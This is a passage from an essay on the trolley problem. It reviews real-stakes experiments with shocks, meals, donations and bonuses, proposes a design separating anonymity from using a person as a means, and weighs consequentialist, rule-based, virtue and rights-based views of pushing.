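In a further experiment, Colman and colleagues added a version of the footbridge case in which participants could save the five meals only by dragging a photo of the single child into the path of the threat. Significantly fewer people judged this permissible than judged using the switch permissible. Participants' actions did not differ significantly between the two versions, but the researchers warn that a non-significant difference does not prove that people act alike in both.

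The children in Uganda couldn't find out who had moved the photo or take revenge, and five meals were at stake in both versions. Participants also didn't have to wonder whether moving the photo would work. If they still thought it worse to use the child than to redirect the threat, doubt about the outcome and fear of the victim's relatives are unlikely to explain the difference. But participants might have cared what the researchers thought of them, and losing a meal is much less serious than being killed.

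Bostyn and Roets replied that these experiments differ in kind from theirs. The researchers had introduced the meals, so every child was at least as well off as without the experiment, and the effects came weeks later on another continent. On this view, participants withheld a benefit from a child rather than harming one. That might explain why real stakes had opposite effects in the two experiments, but nobody has tested it by varying only this feature.

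Colman and colleagues also criticised the deception in the mouse experiment. Many students have heard of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which the shocks were fake, and might suspect the same trick. Bostyn and Roets answered that suspicion depends on whether a set-up is believable, so participants would have been just as suspicious of a real shock. This is true of a single decision, but participants who first saw a shock delivered would have much less reason for doubt when they had to decide again.

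### Shocks for people

Bostyn and a larger team later gave participants that opportunity, with human victims and real shocks. The first version of their preprint, *Beyond Hypotheticals* (Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues, 2024), covers 438 participants. The third version, *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, covers 794 in two studies. The *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* published the final article in 2025.

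In the experiment Bostyn describes in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, participants first answered written dilemmas, such as whether a general should bomb a terrorist hideout if the bombs would also hit a kindergarten. Two weeks later, each participant entered a room where three people sat with electrodes on their wrists. Two of them would receive a painful but safe shock unless the participant redirected it to the third. To do so at close quarters, the participant had to walk up to that person, look them in the eyes and press a button on their shoulder. The participant then watched the shocks and faced the same choice again. The three people were working with the researchers, but the shocks did hurt them.

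The first version of the preprint reports that whether participants had to act up close or could act from a distance made no difference to their choices. The third version also reports no significant effect of physical proximity and, in the second study, no significant effect of whether the people at risk were men or women. Kara-Yakoubian reported an effect of distance in hypothetical dilemmas but cautioned that computer-based dilemmas may not capture how people behave when the stakes are real.

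If people mainly feared the victim's resentment, having to look him in the eyes should have discouraged them. It apparently did not, but he could probably tell who had chosen him even when the participant stayed at a distance, and the other two could resent a participant who did nothing. The result is also weaker evidence about pushing than it may seem, because pressing the shoulder button does not supply the force that hurts the victim, and his pain is not what spares the other two. Greene and colleagues found that bodily force mattered little when the harm was a side effect, so one would not expect a large effect here.

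Written answers predicted real choices "moderately" according to the third version of the preprint, but only very modestly according to Bostyn's essay. In the second round, 35 percent of participants switched their choice according to the first version, and about a third according to the third version. Bostyn writes that a participant's first decision gave no information about his second. This is possible even though two thirds of participants chose the same way twice, because one option may simply have been more popular. If each person acts with probability 0.77 in each round, independently of what he did before, he switches with probability 2 × 0.77 × 0.23, or about 35 percent.

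According to the third version, most people who switched did so to spread the pain fairly. Suppose the same person sits alone in both rounds.

| Participant's choices | Shocks to the person alone | Shocks to each of the pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirects twice | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Redirects once | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Never redirects | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Someone who only wants to minimize the number of shocks will redirect both times, while someone who wants everybody to suffer equally will redirect once, even though this causes an additional shock. When he does nothing in the other round, he seems to be refusing to harm one person to spare two, but he may only be comparing outcomes.

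Other participants thought that pain is easier to bear in company. One remarked that the two at least "have each other". If a shared shock is h times as bad for each person as a shock suffered alone, redirecting the shock from the pair to the one person prevents 2h units of suffering and causes one, so it increases total suffering when h is below 0.5. An experimenter can control who receives a shock but not how bad participants think it is for that person, so participants can value the same outcome differently even when it is real and visible.

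Some participants did give reasons that concerned the act. Some refused on principle to hurt anyone, and some wanted to leave the matter to fate because they did not want to be responsible for choosing the victim. The second reason could express a moral view or a wish to avoid blame, and the participants themselves may not know which.

### Lives, lies and anonymous donations

In *Ends versus Means*, the economists Bénabou, Falk and Henkel (2024) studied choices affecting people who were not in the room. They worked with Operation ASHA, a charity that treats tuberculosis in India. A €380 donation pays for treating five patients and saves one life on average. By default, the donation went to patients in one Indian state. If a participant redirected it to another state, the researchers tripled it, so that it paid for 15 patients and saved three lives on average. Participants watched a skull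 move along a track towards three figures and could pull a slider to divert it towards one.

For some participants, each decision had a 10 percent chance of taking effect, while others knew that their decisions were hypothetical. The analysis covered 548 people, mostly students, who took part online and anonymously. With real donations, 24 percent refused to redirect, compared with 21 percent in the hypothetical version, a difference that was not significant. About a quarter of the same participants also refused to pull the lever in the classic trolley case. A chance of around 10 percent can be enough to affect people's answers. It made a large difference when Bénabou and colleagues asked people to choose between money for themselves and a life-saving donation.

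So about a quarter of people refuse to sacrifice one life for three even when no victim, relative or friend can ever learn of it. But it is hard to call what they refuse killing, because the patients in the first state lose a donation that has not yet reached them. Bénabou and his co-authors themselves note that "not saving" describes this more precisely than causing a death.

Two of their other games resemble the trolley problem less but provide better evidence about acts themselves. In both, one option sends €15 to a charity for children with cancer, and the other gives €2 to another participant. When nothing else was at stake, 93 percent preferred the donation, and the analysis excluded the rest.

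In the lying game, participants could secure the donation only by lying to someone about which of two options would pay that person more. Over 90 percent of recipients follow such messages, and they never learn whether the message was true. Thirty-nine percent of participants refused to lie. In the other game, participants could secure the donation only by anonymously stating that they supported the destruction of the environment. The researchers promised not to use the statement for any other purpose, but 44 percent still refused to make it.

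These participants gave up a result they had favoured, and they had no one to fear. Bénabou and colleagues also reversed the games for a separate sample, so that honesty, or a statement in favour of the environment, led to the donation. In these versions 88 percent chose honesty and 96 percent chose the statement, so confusion explains little of the original results. People evidently dislike some acts even when the consequences for others are good and almost certain. The participants may also have wanted to avoid feeling ashamed, but that shame, like guilt about pushing, presumably comes from what they think of the act.

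Refusing in one game barely predicted a person's choices in the others. The tuberculosis decision correlated at 0.16 with the decision about lying and at most 0.06 with the remaining four. There was no sign of a group of people who consistently put principles before results.

### One-dollar bonuses on the tracks

In Dickinson's Payoff-Trolley Game, the trolley threatened participants' pay instead of people. The 301 online participants saw 15 scenarios with zero, one, three or five money bags on each track. Each bag stood for another participant's $1 bonus, and the trolley would destroy the bags on the main track unless the participant pulled a lever to send it down the side track. Dickinson later drew one scenario at random, formed groups of the required size, and selected one member of each group as the decision-maker. Decision-makers stayed anonymous, and their own bonuses were safe.

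Dickinson studied two kinds of choice that he considered immoral. An omission meant doing nothing when the main track held more bonuses, and a commission meant pulling the lever when the side track held more or, on a looser definition, at least as many. The percentages he reports imply that only about 14 of the 301 participants ever made such an omission. About 40 failed to minimise the loss in at least one of the six scenarios with unequal numbers of bonuses on both tracks, so at least 26 must have pulled the lever when this destroyed more bonuses. Harmful acts were therefore, if anything, more common than harmful omissions.

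Ties allow a cleaner comparison of acts and omissions, because the same number of people lose a dollar either way. Pulling the lever reduced the loss in 40 percent of scenarios, and participants pulled it in about 41 percent of all scenarios. Since almost everyone pulled it when doing so reduced the loss, at least four in five must have left it alone in a typical tie. Participants preferred not to act in ties, but almost all acted when doing so saved as few as two bonuses on balance.

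This resembles a tie-breaker more than a serious objection to causing harm. In the 42-country survey, about a fifth of people refused to pull the lever when lives were at stake. The refusals may have become rarer because nobody could blame the decision-maker, or simply because a dollar is not a life. (The pictures also labelled the bags as $5 by mistake, although the instructions said $1 throughout.)

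All participants had answered hypothetical trolley dilemmas about lives four or five years earlier. Those who always chose the smaller loss in those dilemmas were 13 percentage points more likely to do so throughout the new game. When Dickinson looked only at scenarios with bonuses on both tracks, the ones that require a sacrifice, the difference was 7 points and of borderline significance. Any link is notable given the years between the two tests and the change in stakes from lives to money.

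### Imagined and actual refusals

Three of the experiments compared a real choice with a hypothetical version of the same choice. The table gives the share of participants who refused to redirect the harm.

| Experiment | Refused when imagined | Refused when real |
|---|---|---|
| Shocks for mice | 34% | 16% |
| Meals, British participants | 9% | 20% |
| Meals, Chinese participants | 27% | 51% |
| Tuberculosis treatment | 21% | 24% |

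Real stakes lowered refusal in one experiment, raised it in another and made little difference in the third. If people refused in surveys mainly because they did not believe the story, real stakes should have lowered refusal every time. Colman and colleagues mention a different explanation, that people who answer calmly misjudge how they will feel when the choice is real. This could explain a change in either direction, depending on whether real harm to the one or to the many is more upsetting. It therefore does not predict which experiments will raise refusal.

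### Which consequences each design removes

To use these experiments as evidence about the footbridge case, we need to know which of the usual consequences each one left in place.

| Design | At stake | Is the outcome certain? | Can the victim identify the chooser? | Who observes? | Is revenge possible? | Means or side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mice | Painful shock to one or five mice | Stated as certain but widely doubted | No | Experimenter in the room | No | Side effect |
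| People | Painful shock to one or two people | Yes, and visible before the second round | Yes | The three people and the experimenter | Yes, after the session | Side effect |
| Meals, switch | Meals of one or five children | Yes | No | Researchers | No | Side effect |
| Meals, photo | Meals of one or five children | Yes | No | Researchers | No | Means |
| Tuberculosis | One or three lives on average | No, and only a 10% chance of taking effect | No | Researchers, who see anonymous data | No | Side effect |
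| Lying game | €2 for a person or €15 for charity | Nearly | No | Researchers, who see anonymous data | No | Means |
| Payoff-Trolley Game | $1 bonuses of up to five people per track | Yes, if the scenario is drawn | No | Researcher, who sees anonymous data | No | Side effect |

The experiment with human victims removes only doubt about the outcome. Its participants had more to fear from other people than someone answering a survey, since all three could recognise them in the corridor. The mouse experiment rules out revenge, but its participants still had an audience, and it did not fully remove doubt about the outcome. The designs with meals, donations and bonuses go furthest in removing social consequences, because nobody affected can punish the chooser or refuse to work with him. He has only his own conscience and the opinion of distant researchers to consider.

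The uncertainty in the tuberculosis design is harmless. The 10 percent chance applies whether or not the participant redirects the donation, so it makes both outcomes less likely without changing which is better. Suspicion that the shock machine is fake has the same effect.

The last column matters most for the footbridge case. By Thomson's test, the harm in most of these designs is a side effect. If the single mouse vanished, the shock could go to an empty cage and the five would still be safe. The same is true of the third chair in the shock experiment, the patients who lose their donation, and the bonuses on the side track. These designs redirect a threat or a benefit, as the switch case does. Bostyn and his co-authors acknowledge that they modelled the mouse dilemma on the switch and argue that this does not affect their conclusions. It need not affect a comparison of imagined and real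 choices, but redirecting a shock does not show that a person would push anyone. These designs can mainly help explain why some people refuse to pull the lever.

Only dragging the photo and telling the lie involve using the victim as a means. The lie has no matching version in which the recipient loses his €2 as a side effect, so we cannot tell how much of the reluctance comes from using him rather than from a dislike of lying. The photo does have a matching version, but everyone who moved it was equally safe from the child's relatives. No experiment here varies both whether people can face social consequences and whether the victim is used as a means. Comparing the shock experiment with the donation experiment cannot separate these effects, because the two experiments also differ in almost every other way.

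### An experiment that varies anonymity and means separately

A suitable experiment would need four groups and could avoid deception by using money. Each session would have seven people. Six would each hold a $10 bonus, and the seventh, the chooser, would receive a fixed fee whatever he decided. A computer would cancel five of the bonuses after 30 seconds unless the chooser clicked a button.

In the side-effect version, clicking redirects the cancellation to the sixth person, who loses $10. In the means version, clicking takes the sixth person's $10 and spends it on a fee that stops the cancellation. Without a sixth person, the chooser in the side-effect version could still redirect the cancellation to an empty account, but in the means version he would have no money for the fee. The payoffs are the same in both versions. If the chooser clicks, five people keep their bonuses, one loses his,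 and $10 goes back to the researchers. If he does nothing, one person keeps his bonus and $50 goes back. The chooser makes the same click in both versions, so differences in bodily force cannot affect the result.

Half the choosers in each version would decide anonymously. They would draw a sealed code and collect their fee from somebody who did not know what they had done, so not even the researchers could connect a choice with a person. The other half would know in advance that the six would see their name, face and decision, whether or not they clicked, and then spend ten minutes in a room with them. Nobody could take money from the chooser, because that would change the payoffs. All choosers would first watch practice rounds with real payments, and afterwards estimate how likely each result had been.

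The gap that matters here is the percentage who refuse in the means version minus the percentage who refuse in the side-effect version. The numbers below are only illustrations.

| What causes the gap | Gap when anonymous | Gap when identified |
|---|---|---|
| Only expected reactions from others | 0 points | 20 points |
| Only an objection to using the person | 20 points | 20 points |
| Both equally | 10 points | 20 points |

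Comparing two gaps requires many participants. If about 30 percent refuse, detecting a 10-point difference between the gaps with 80 percent probability takes roughly 660 choosers in each of the four groups, or about 2,600 in total. An experiment the size of the one by Bénabou and colleagues would probably miss a difference of that size. Evans and Brandt found the same problem in the mouse data.

It would also help to ask other participants to judge whether the click is permissible, without clicking themselves. In the experiment with the children's meals, using the child affected what people judged permissible but had no detectable effect on what they did, so a study of choices alone might find no difference to explain. The anonymous groups would show whether people object to using someone when they expect no penalty, but not where the objection came from.

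## What the findings mean for theories of right and wrong

Explaining why people refuse to push does not settle whether they are right to refuse. Even if people in a completely anonymous experiment refused to use someone as a means, they could be wrong. Philosophers have defended the refusal in several ways, and most of their arguments appeal to consequences at some point, though not always to those of the push itself.

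### A push that nobody will ever discover

A consequentialist who wants to agree that pushing is wrong can argue that a real push would probably have worse results than standing still, since it may fail, start a feud or encourage others to imitate it with poor judgment. If an act is wrong whenever some alternative would have better results, then it is usually wrong to push someone off a real footbridge. The claim about results is clearly plausible in some cases. For example, a Yali man who expects a diverted tree to start a feud across two villages has a consequentialist reason not to divert it.

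Critics can answer with a case that removes almost all the indirect consequences. Suppose that Anna is alone on a footbridge at night with a stranger who has no family or friends. She knows for certain that the trolley will kill five people and that his body would stop it. There are no cameras, the police will conclude that he slipped, and Anna will die in her sleep that night without telling anybody. In the earlier inequality, p, q and d are all 1, R is 0, and C is close to 0. Pushing him saves a net four lives and has almost no other effects. It still seems wrong to many people, and if they are right, indirect consequences cannot explain why.

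Bernard Williams examined appeals to indirect consequences in *Utilitarianism For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973). In his best-known example, a traveller called Jim arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain offers to free the other nineteen if Jim kills one villager himself. Williams thought the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should accept, but denied that this is obvious. He did not think a utilitarian could reach a different answer by counting indirect consequences.

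One of his complaints was that people demand very little evidence for such effects when the effects support the conventional answer. Some utilitarians, for example, have argued against telling a particular lie because it would make the world at large less truthful. Nobody would accept such a weak prediction as a reason for doing something shocking. A utilitarian needs a reason even for a presumption in favour of conventional behaviour, since a possible harm has the same weight whichever option it counts against. By this standard, it is reasonable to doubt that a body will stop a trolley, but not to predict that one push will make a whole country afraid of railway platforms, unless the push will be widely reported.

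Williams also considered the agent's guilt. If an act has the best results before anyone counts the guilt, an agent who feels guilty because he thinks he acted wrongly is mistaken by utilitarian standards. His suffering is real, but it is only one person's, and in Jim's case nineteen lives are at stake. Williams even thought there was a strong argument for giving such feelings no weight. If a prejudiced majority is distressed by the mere presence of a harmless minority, a utilitarian who counts distress that rests on irrational views may have to support removing the minority. If he discounts that distress, he should discount the guilt as well. A classical utilitarian would resist discounting the guilt, since he counts suffering whatever its cause, but he would find it hard to make one person's guilt outweigh four lives.

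Imitation does harm only when people copy the act in the wrong situations. Williams accepted that such confusions are real and that a utilitarian has to count them. But nobody can copy Anna, because nobody knows what she did.

A consequentialist can accept that Anna should push. In *Secrecy in consequentialism*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer defend the view of the nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick that it is sometimes right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly or to recommend in public. This view is consistent, but keeping the act secret is not enough. If people knew that their neighbours accepted this principle, anyone alone on a footbridge with a stranger would have reason to be nervous, even if no secret push ever came to light. The principle would therefore have to stay secret too, as Sidgwick accepted. Hooker (2010), in *Publicity in morality*, points out that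 this kind of consequentialism also judges blaming and recommending by their results, so an act can be right even though it would be wrong to recommend it in private. He also notes that de Lazari-Radek and Singer accept strong consequentialist reasons for openness in most circumstances. Anna's case is unusual because those reasons hardly apply.

### Firm rules against pushing

Consequentialists who dislike this conclusion can assess rules or habits instead of single acts. The philosopher R. M. Hare distinguished two levels of moral thinking. At the intuitive level, people follow simple principles they learned early and feel strongly about, such as a principle against killing. At the critical level, when they have enough time and information, they use consequences to choose these principles and resolve conflicts between them. On Hare's view, Anna's push could be right even though a well-brought-up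 person would not do it. Rule consequentialists judge the act itself by the best rules, so they can hold that the push would be wrong.

A firm rule can save lives when people are bad at recognising exceptions. Suppose that 100 people each believe they must push somebody to save five others, but only ten of them are right. In the other 90 cases, either the trolley would have stopped anyway or the push would not stop it. If all 100 push, they kill 100 people and save 50. If they all follow a rule against pushing, those 50 die but the 100 live. The rule saves more lives as long as fewer than one in five are right, the same threshold as the 0.2 chance of success in the earlier calculation.

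But the ten who were right each let five people die. If one of them knows that he is right, it is hard to see why a rule that exists to save lives should stop him from saving them. J. J. C. Smart, who wrote the other half of Williams's book, called obedience in such a case "rule-worship". Williams compared such rules to the way a company handles gas bills. The company may lose less by letting a small error through than by stopping the process to correct it. Once somebody has stopped the process and found the error, though, there is no point in leaving it uncorrected. A rule against pushing is similarly useful to people who cannot tell whether their case is an exception, but in the example Anna knows the facts, so she can tell.

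Freiman (2015), in *How Neuroscience Can Vindicate Moral Intuition*, considers several replies, including Hooker's. Hooker denies that rule consequentialism rests on a basic commitment to maximising the good, and defends it because it agrees with people's considered moral judgements. The theory can therefore forbid the act with the best consequences without contradicting itself. But if judgements such as "pushing is wrong" help support the theory, the theory cannot give them much independent support. Freiman adds that this defence has little to offer people who became consequentialists because they distrusted such judgements.

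Another possibility is that it can be rational to stick to a good plan even when a particular step does harm. Freiman answers with an example from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. A country builds a machine that retaliates automatically, to deter attacks. An enemy attacks anyway, and the machine breaks down. The threat may have been a good idea, but it has failed, and it is not irrational to decide not to retaliate by hand. Anna's refusal would be like retaliating by hand, because she would let five people die for the sake of a rule whose benefits do not depend on what she does.

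The remaining option, which Freiman thinks Greene needs for much of everyday life, is for people to refuse to push because they find pushing wrong in itself, not because they see the rule as a means to good results. Freiman explains why this might matter with Greene's example of two criminals, Art and Bud. Art programs a robot to punish Bud if Bud confesses. The threat works only if nobody can stop the robot, because once Bud has confessed, Art will have no reason to punish him. Moral feelings play the same role as the robot, and a person who regards his own as useful illusions can, in effect, switch them off.

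The same difficulty arises on the footbridge. People can stand beside railway lines without fear because almost everyone refuses to push. One secret push would not change this, so anyone who calculates the consequences has a reason to make an exception. If everyone reasoned this way, this trust would disappear. It survives because most people are strongly averse to pushing and do not work out each time whether holding back is worthwhile. Freiman concludes that such feelings can be a good guide to conduct even if utilitarianism is the correct standard of right and wrong.

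This is a good argument for raising people who would not push, but it does not show that Anna's refusal would have the best results. Hare could accept this. He thought that intuitions trained on ordinary cases were bound to lead to odd judgments in fantastic ones, and that this was no objection to utilitarianism. His position is coherent, but it implies that good people will sometimes do the wrong thing because they are good. A rule consequentialist avoids this implication, but has to explain why Anna must still follow the rule when doing so leads to four more deaths and does nothing to preserve the rule.

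### The sort of person who could push

Many people react to the footbridge case by thinking about the person who pushes. Few would want to share an office with someone who had thrown a stranger off a bridge because he calculated that it would save more lives, and their fear would be reasonable. Human minds are alike enough that we can learn a lot from one act about how a person will behave elsewhere, and someone who can kill at close quarters because of a calculation is unlikely to be gentle and predictable otherwise. People have to judge each other by what humans are usually like, even though we can imagine a creature that pushes people only when this saves lives and is harmless the rest of the time.

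This reasoning applies much more to someone who actually pushes than to someone who ticks "yes" in a survey. It also doesn't by itself show that pushing is wrong. Even if only a dangerous person could push, and nobody ought to be dangerous, it doesn't follow that nobody ought to push, because a bad disposition can lead to a right act. A man with no fear of heights may endanger his climbing partners, yet he does the right thing when he walks along a ledge to rescue a child.

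A push also reveals a disposition that was already there. If the colleague had stood still, he would have been just as dangerous, his coworkers would not have known it, and five people would have died instead of one. Pushing might also make it easier for him to kill the next time. That would count against the act, but it is another indirect consequence, and it does not apply to Anna, who will not have a next time.

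A virtue ethicist can link right acts to good character by defining a right act as one that a good person would do in the circumstances. We then need to know whether a good person could push. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane, in *Moral Dilemmas*, cite the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse's view that a virtuous person facing a tragic choice acts only with great hesitation and regret. They also report that people become morally outraged at those who find such choices easy. A pusher may therefore frighten us partly because we imagine him finding it easy. Someone who pushed in horror and never got over it might not be a danger to others.

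Consequentialists can also value reluctance to cause innocent deaths. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane note that many utilitarians would want people to have this reluctance because reluctant people tend to do more good, even if they ought to overcome it in some situations. So parents may do well to raise children who could never push anyone, even if pushing would occasionally be right. The trust games give little reason to think that observers can judge character well from people's answers to dilemmas.

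### A claim against being used

In the arguments so far, the man on the bridge has mattered mainly as one possible death among six. Many non-consequentialists think he also has a claim that other people not use his body or life to benefit others without his consent. On their view, pushing him violates this claim, and saving a net four lives is not enough to override it, so the push is wrong even when Anna does it in secret.

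As Williams explains, someone who rejects consequentialism only has to think that an act can sometimes be right even though a different act would lead to a better state of affairs. They can refuse to push one person to save five and still be willing to push one to save a million.

A consequentialist may ask why, if using people is so bad, we should not try to have as few people used as possible. Suppose that five other people are each about to push a stranger to his death, and that Anna can stop them all only by pushing hers. A consequentialist who counts being used as an extra harm will tell her to push, so that one person is used instead of five. In a similar case that Williams discusses, a man may think that the world is better when more people keep their promises, and also that he should keep his own even if this leads several others to break theirs. In the same way, the stranger's claim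 limits what Anna may do to him, but does not require her to reduce the number of such violations in the world. Some people find this puzzling, but it shows that the view is more than consequentialism with one more bad result to count.

To test whether people accept such a claim, researchers need cases in which pushing would not have worse results than standing still, because the main theories agree that pushing is wrong when its results would be worse.

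| View | An ordinary push, with all its risks | Anna's push |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism about single acts | Usually wrong | Right |
| Hare's two-level view | Usually wrong | Right, although a well-brought-up person would refuse |
| Rule consequentialism | Wrong | Wrong, unless the best rules contain an exception for her |
| Claim against being used | Wrong | Wrong |

If a respondent who refuses to push is thinking of an ordinary push, his answer is consistent with every row of the table. If he accepts that the results would be as good as in Anna's case, he is not judging the act by its own results, but he might still be following a rule that he values for its usual effects.

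The philosopher Jeff McMahan, quoted in Klampfer's *Moral Thought-Experiments, Intuitions, and Heuristics* (2018), recommends an even stricter comparison. The agent makes the same movements in both cases, with identical consequences, and the only difference is that the harm is a means in one and a side effect in the other. The lever and the push are a poor pair by this standard because they also differ in bodily force and in how likely they seem to work. Waving and beckoning come closer to meeting it, and the students in Limerick did judge the two kinds of death differently.

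But no number of such answers could establish that the man has the claim. Klampfer points out that when pollsters ask whether torturing suspected terrorists can be justified, everyone treats the replies as evidence of what people think. When a philosopher asks about torture in a thought experiment with the same information, the replies are meant to show whether torture is wrong. Anyone who treats them differently has to explain why the philosopher's replies have more authority.

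The answers would not clearly support the claim anyway. In the 42-country survey, most people accepted the sacrifice on the loop, but only about half accepted the push. If majorities settled the matter, people would have a claim against being pushed in some countries but not in others, and apparently a weaker claim, or none, against being used on a loop. A survey can at most rule out other explanations of a judgement, such as doubt about whether the push will work.

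Philosophers therefore need other support for the claim. One way is to see whether it makes sense of different cases. In what Kamm calls the Transplant Case, someone kills one person for organs that will save five. A claim against being used would explain why this seems wrong, although there is no trolley and nobody is pushed. (A consequentialist can reply that patients would become afraid of hospitals, and the argument about secrecy starts again.)

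Another way is to reason from something people already accept. In her 2008 paper, Thomson argued that nobody has to give up his own life to save five strangers, and that it is therefore wrong to impose this sacrifice on somebody else. This rules out pulling the lever as well as pushing, so she gave up her earlier view that the bystander may turn the trolley, a view Kamm tries to help defend. If Thomson was right in 2008, about four in five respondents are wrong about the lever. One could reject her argument by denying that a person who may spare himself must also spare others, but the number of respondents who disagree with her would not refute it.

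### Whether its causes discredit the intuition

Greene and the philosopher Peter Singer argue that some intuitions deserve less weight because of how people came to have them. As Freiman summarises the argument, face-to-face violence was a danger throughout human evolution, so people developed a strong emotional reaction to it. They have no such reaction to killing with a switch, because switches did not exist while humans were evolving. Evolution favoured the reaction because it helped people survive and cooperate, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if it also matched the truth about right and wrong. On this view, people should rely less on the feeling that pushing is wrong and more on reasoning about harms and benefits.

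This argument depends on a moral premise as well as a psychological one. Greene accepts that people cannot work out what they ought to do from psychology alone. He thinks they can use it to learn which features of an act they are responding to, and then ask whether those features ought to matter. If they conclude that bodily force should not matter, they have a reason to distrust any judgement that depends on it. Greene calls the result a "double-wide reflective equilibrium", meaning a set of moral views that also fits what people know about their own psychology.

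It is easy to accept that bodily force is morally irrelevant, but force accounts for only part of the gap between the lever and the push. Respondents also object to using a person as a means when nobody touches him, and many philosophers still think, on reflection, that this matters. Greene suspects that the distinction may reflect a limitation of the human mind rather than a deep moral truth. But showing how the mind produces a distinction does not show that the distinction is unimportant, since people also need some mental mechanism to notice that five is more than one.

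An intuition learned from ordinary consequences is harder to assess. If people dislike pushing because pushes have usually ended badly, a consequentialist has particular reason to respect the feeling on a real bridge. Anna has much less reason to rely on it, because she already knows how her push will end. (Railton and Greene disagree about how much people learn beyond the fact that pushes usually end badly.) The intuition's origin can therefore make it a better guide to everyday behaviour but weaker evidence about the stipulated case.

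If people feel that pushing is wrong because pushes usually do harm, that is also a problem for non-consequentialists, because the feeling is then weak evidence that the man has a claim against being pushed even when pushing does good overall. A non-consequentialist could reply that people might learn about moral claims through harm. A boy who shoves another child sees him cry and hears him protest, and may come to understand that he has no right to push other people around. No experiment discussed so far shows whether people learn this or only that pushing leads to trouble.

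If partner choice produced the refusal instead, the feeling spread because it benefited the people who had it. It would then be a less reliable sign of what is best for everyone, let alone for the five on the track. But a feeling that spread this way can still be useful to a community. Freiman argues that feelings suited to small groups, where people met repeatedly, may be especially valuable now that people deal with strangers they will never see again. A stranger cannot expect to be repaid for behaving well, so a strong feeling that makes him behave well anyway is useful.

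The other half of the argument, that reasoning favours the sacrifice, is weaker than it looks. In his exchange with Conway, Kahane doubts that people need much effort to work out that five is more than one. If the effort goes into overcoming a strong intuition, that doesn't show that they should overcome it. Someone might need the same kind of effort to walk away from a train wreck despite an urge to help. Reasoning about harms and benefits also has to start from the view that each life counts equally, and a debunker who distrusts intuitions because of their causes should ask what causes this view too.

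People sometimes dismiss a refusal to push as squeamishness, which sounds like a simpler version of Greene's argument. Williams thought this accusation adds no new argument. A person who refuses to push can accept it if he views his feelings as a utilitarian would, as unpleasant experiences to weigh against other people's lives, but he need not view them that way. To him, the feeling expresses the thought that pushing is wrong. He may be mistaken, but the unpleasantness of the feeling is no reason to think so. A good debunking argument at least gives him a reason, by identifying something he is responding to that he would agree does not matter.

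### Are the cases too unrealistic to be useful?

Some philosophers blame the cases for the lack of progress. Fried (2012), in *What does matter?*, objects that trolley problems involve known consequences, identifiable victims close to the agent, and individuals who face a single decision. Outside criminal law, almost all harm to others comes from useful activities that put unknown people at some risk. A city that runs its trolleys faster gets thousands of people home earlier and will probably kill somebody eventually, but nobody can know whom. The city cannot work out how fast its trolleys may run from a principle against using people as means. Fried concludes that non-consequentialist principles will have at best marginal importance if they cannot deal with risk.

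In his commentary on Derek Parfit's *On What Matters*, Allen Wood objected that trolley problems leave out the rights and entitlements people have in real situations. Railway staff, for instance, have duties towards passengers and workmen that a passer-by lacks, and a passer-by normally has no right to touch the switch.

Klampfer goes further and denies that intuitions about such cases are evidence for moral principles at all. He thinks that people answer difficult moral questions by unconsciously substituting easier ones. A person asked whether an act is wrong may instead judge whether it resembles acts that are usually wrong. This works well enough in ordinary life, because the features people notice normally go together with the features that matter. Philosophers construct thought experiments by separating these features, so the shortcut is likely to fail in the cases that interest them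 most. For example, when the psychologist Jonathan Haidt gave people a story about incest that ruled out the usual harms, they still condemned it.

On this account, a respondent could believe everything in the story, including that the push is certain to save five people, and still answer as if he had read about an assault. Klampfer's objection therefore differs from the complaint about closed worlds, which was that respondents add considerations of their own.

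The main defence of artificial cases is that they give philosophers control. McMahan, as Klampfer quotes him, points out that real historical examples come with associations and moral differences that are irrelevant to the question. An invented case can leave these out. The riskiness of real pushes is no objection to a case meant to test whether using a person matters in itself, because the case is designed to exclude that risk. Williams accepted that examples often beg questions by restricting the options or ignoring how the agent got into the situation, but he thought critics should try to improve defective examples. Anyone who rejects every imagined case will have trouble discussing real ones, because people often think about a real choice by asking what they would say if it were slightly different.

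I find this defence convincing when a philosopher uses Anna's case to find out what a principle implies, because that does not depend on anyone's gut reaction. The case shows that a consequentialist about single acts has to approve of a secret push, however unlikely such a push is. I don't find the defence convincing when a philosopher treats a quick reaction to Anna as evidence that the push is wrong. He controls the text, but he also needs the reaction to respond only to what is in it, and the belief checks showed that few respondents are certain that the push will save the five. Klampfer does not object to hypothetical reasoning in general, and he admits that much of his evidence concerns judgements of blame, so it may not extend to every judgement about what is right.

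He also stresses that an answer to a thought experiment usually fits several principles equally well. This is one reason a refusal to push does not show that the respondent is a deontologist. The respondent may be a consequentialist who doubts the push will work, a rule consequentialist, or someone with no theory who finds the idea horrible. A willingness to push does not rule out deontology either, because a threshold deontologist may think five lives are enough to override the man's claim.

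Conway reports that, among 273 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, consequentialists endorsed sacrifices more often than deontologists and virtue ethicists did. But it would be a mistake to infer a theory from the answer of someone who has never studied one. According to Conway and Kahane, people who care strongly about being moral tend to be both more averse to harming someone and more concerned about outcomes than others are. In standard dilemmas, the harm always leads to the better outcome, so these two tendencies favor opposite answers and mostly cancel out. Someone who refuses to push may therefore care more about the five than someone who would push without hesitation.
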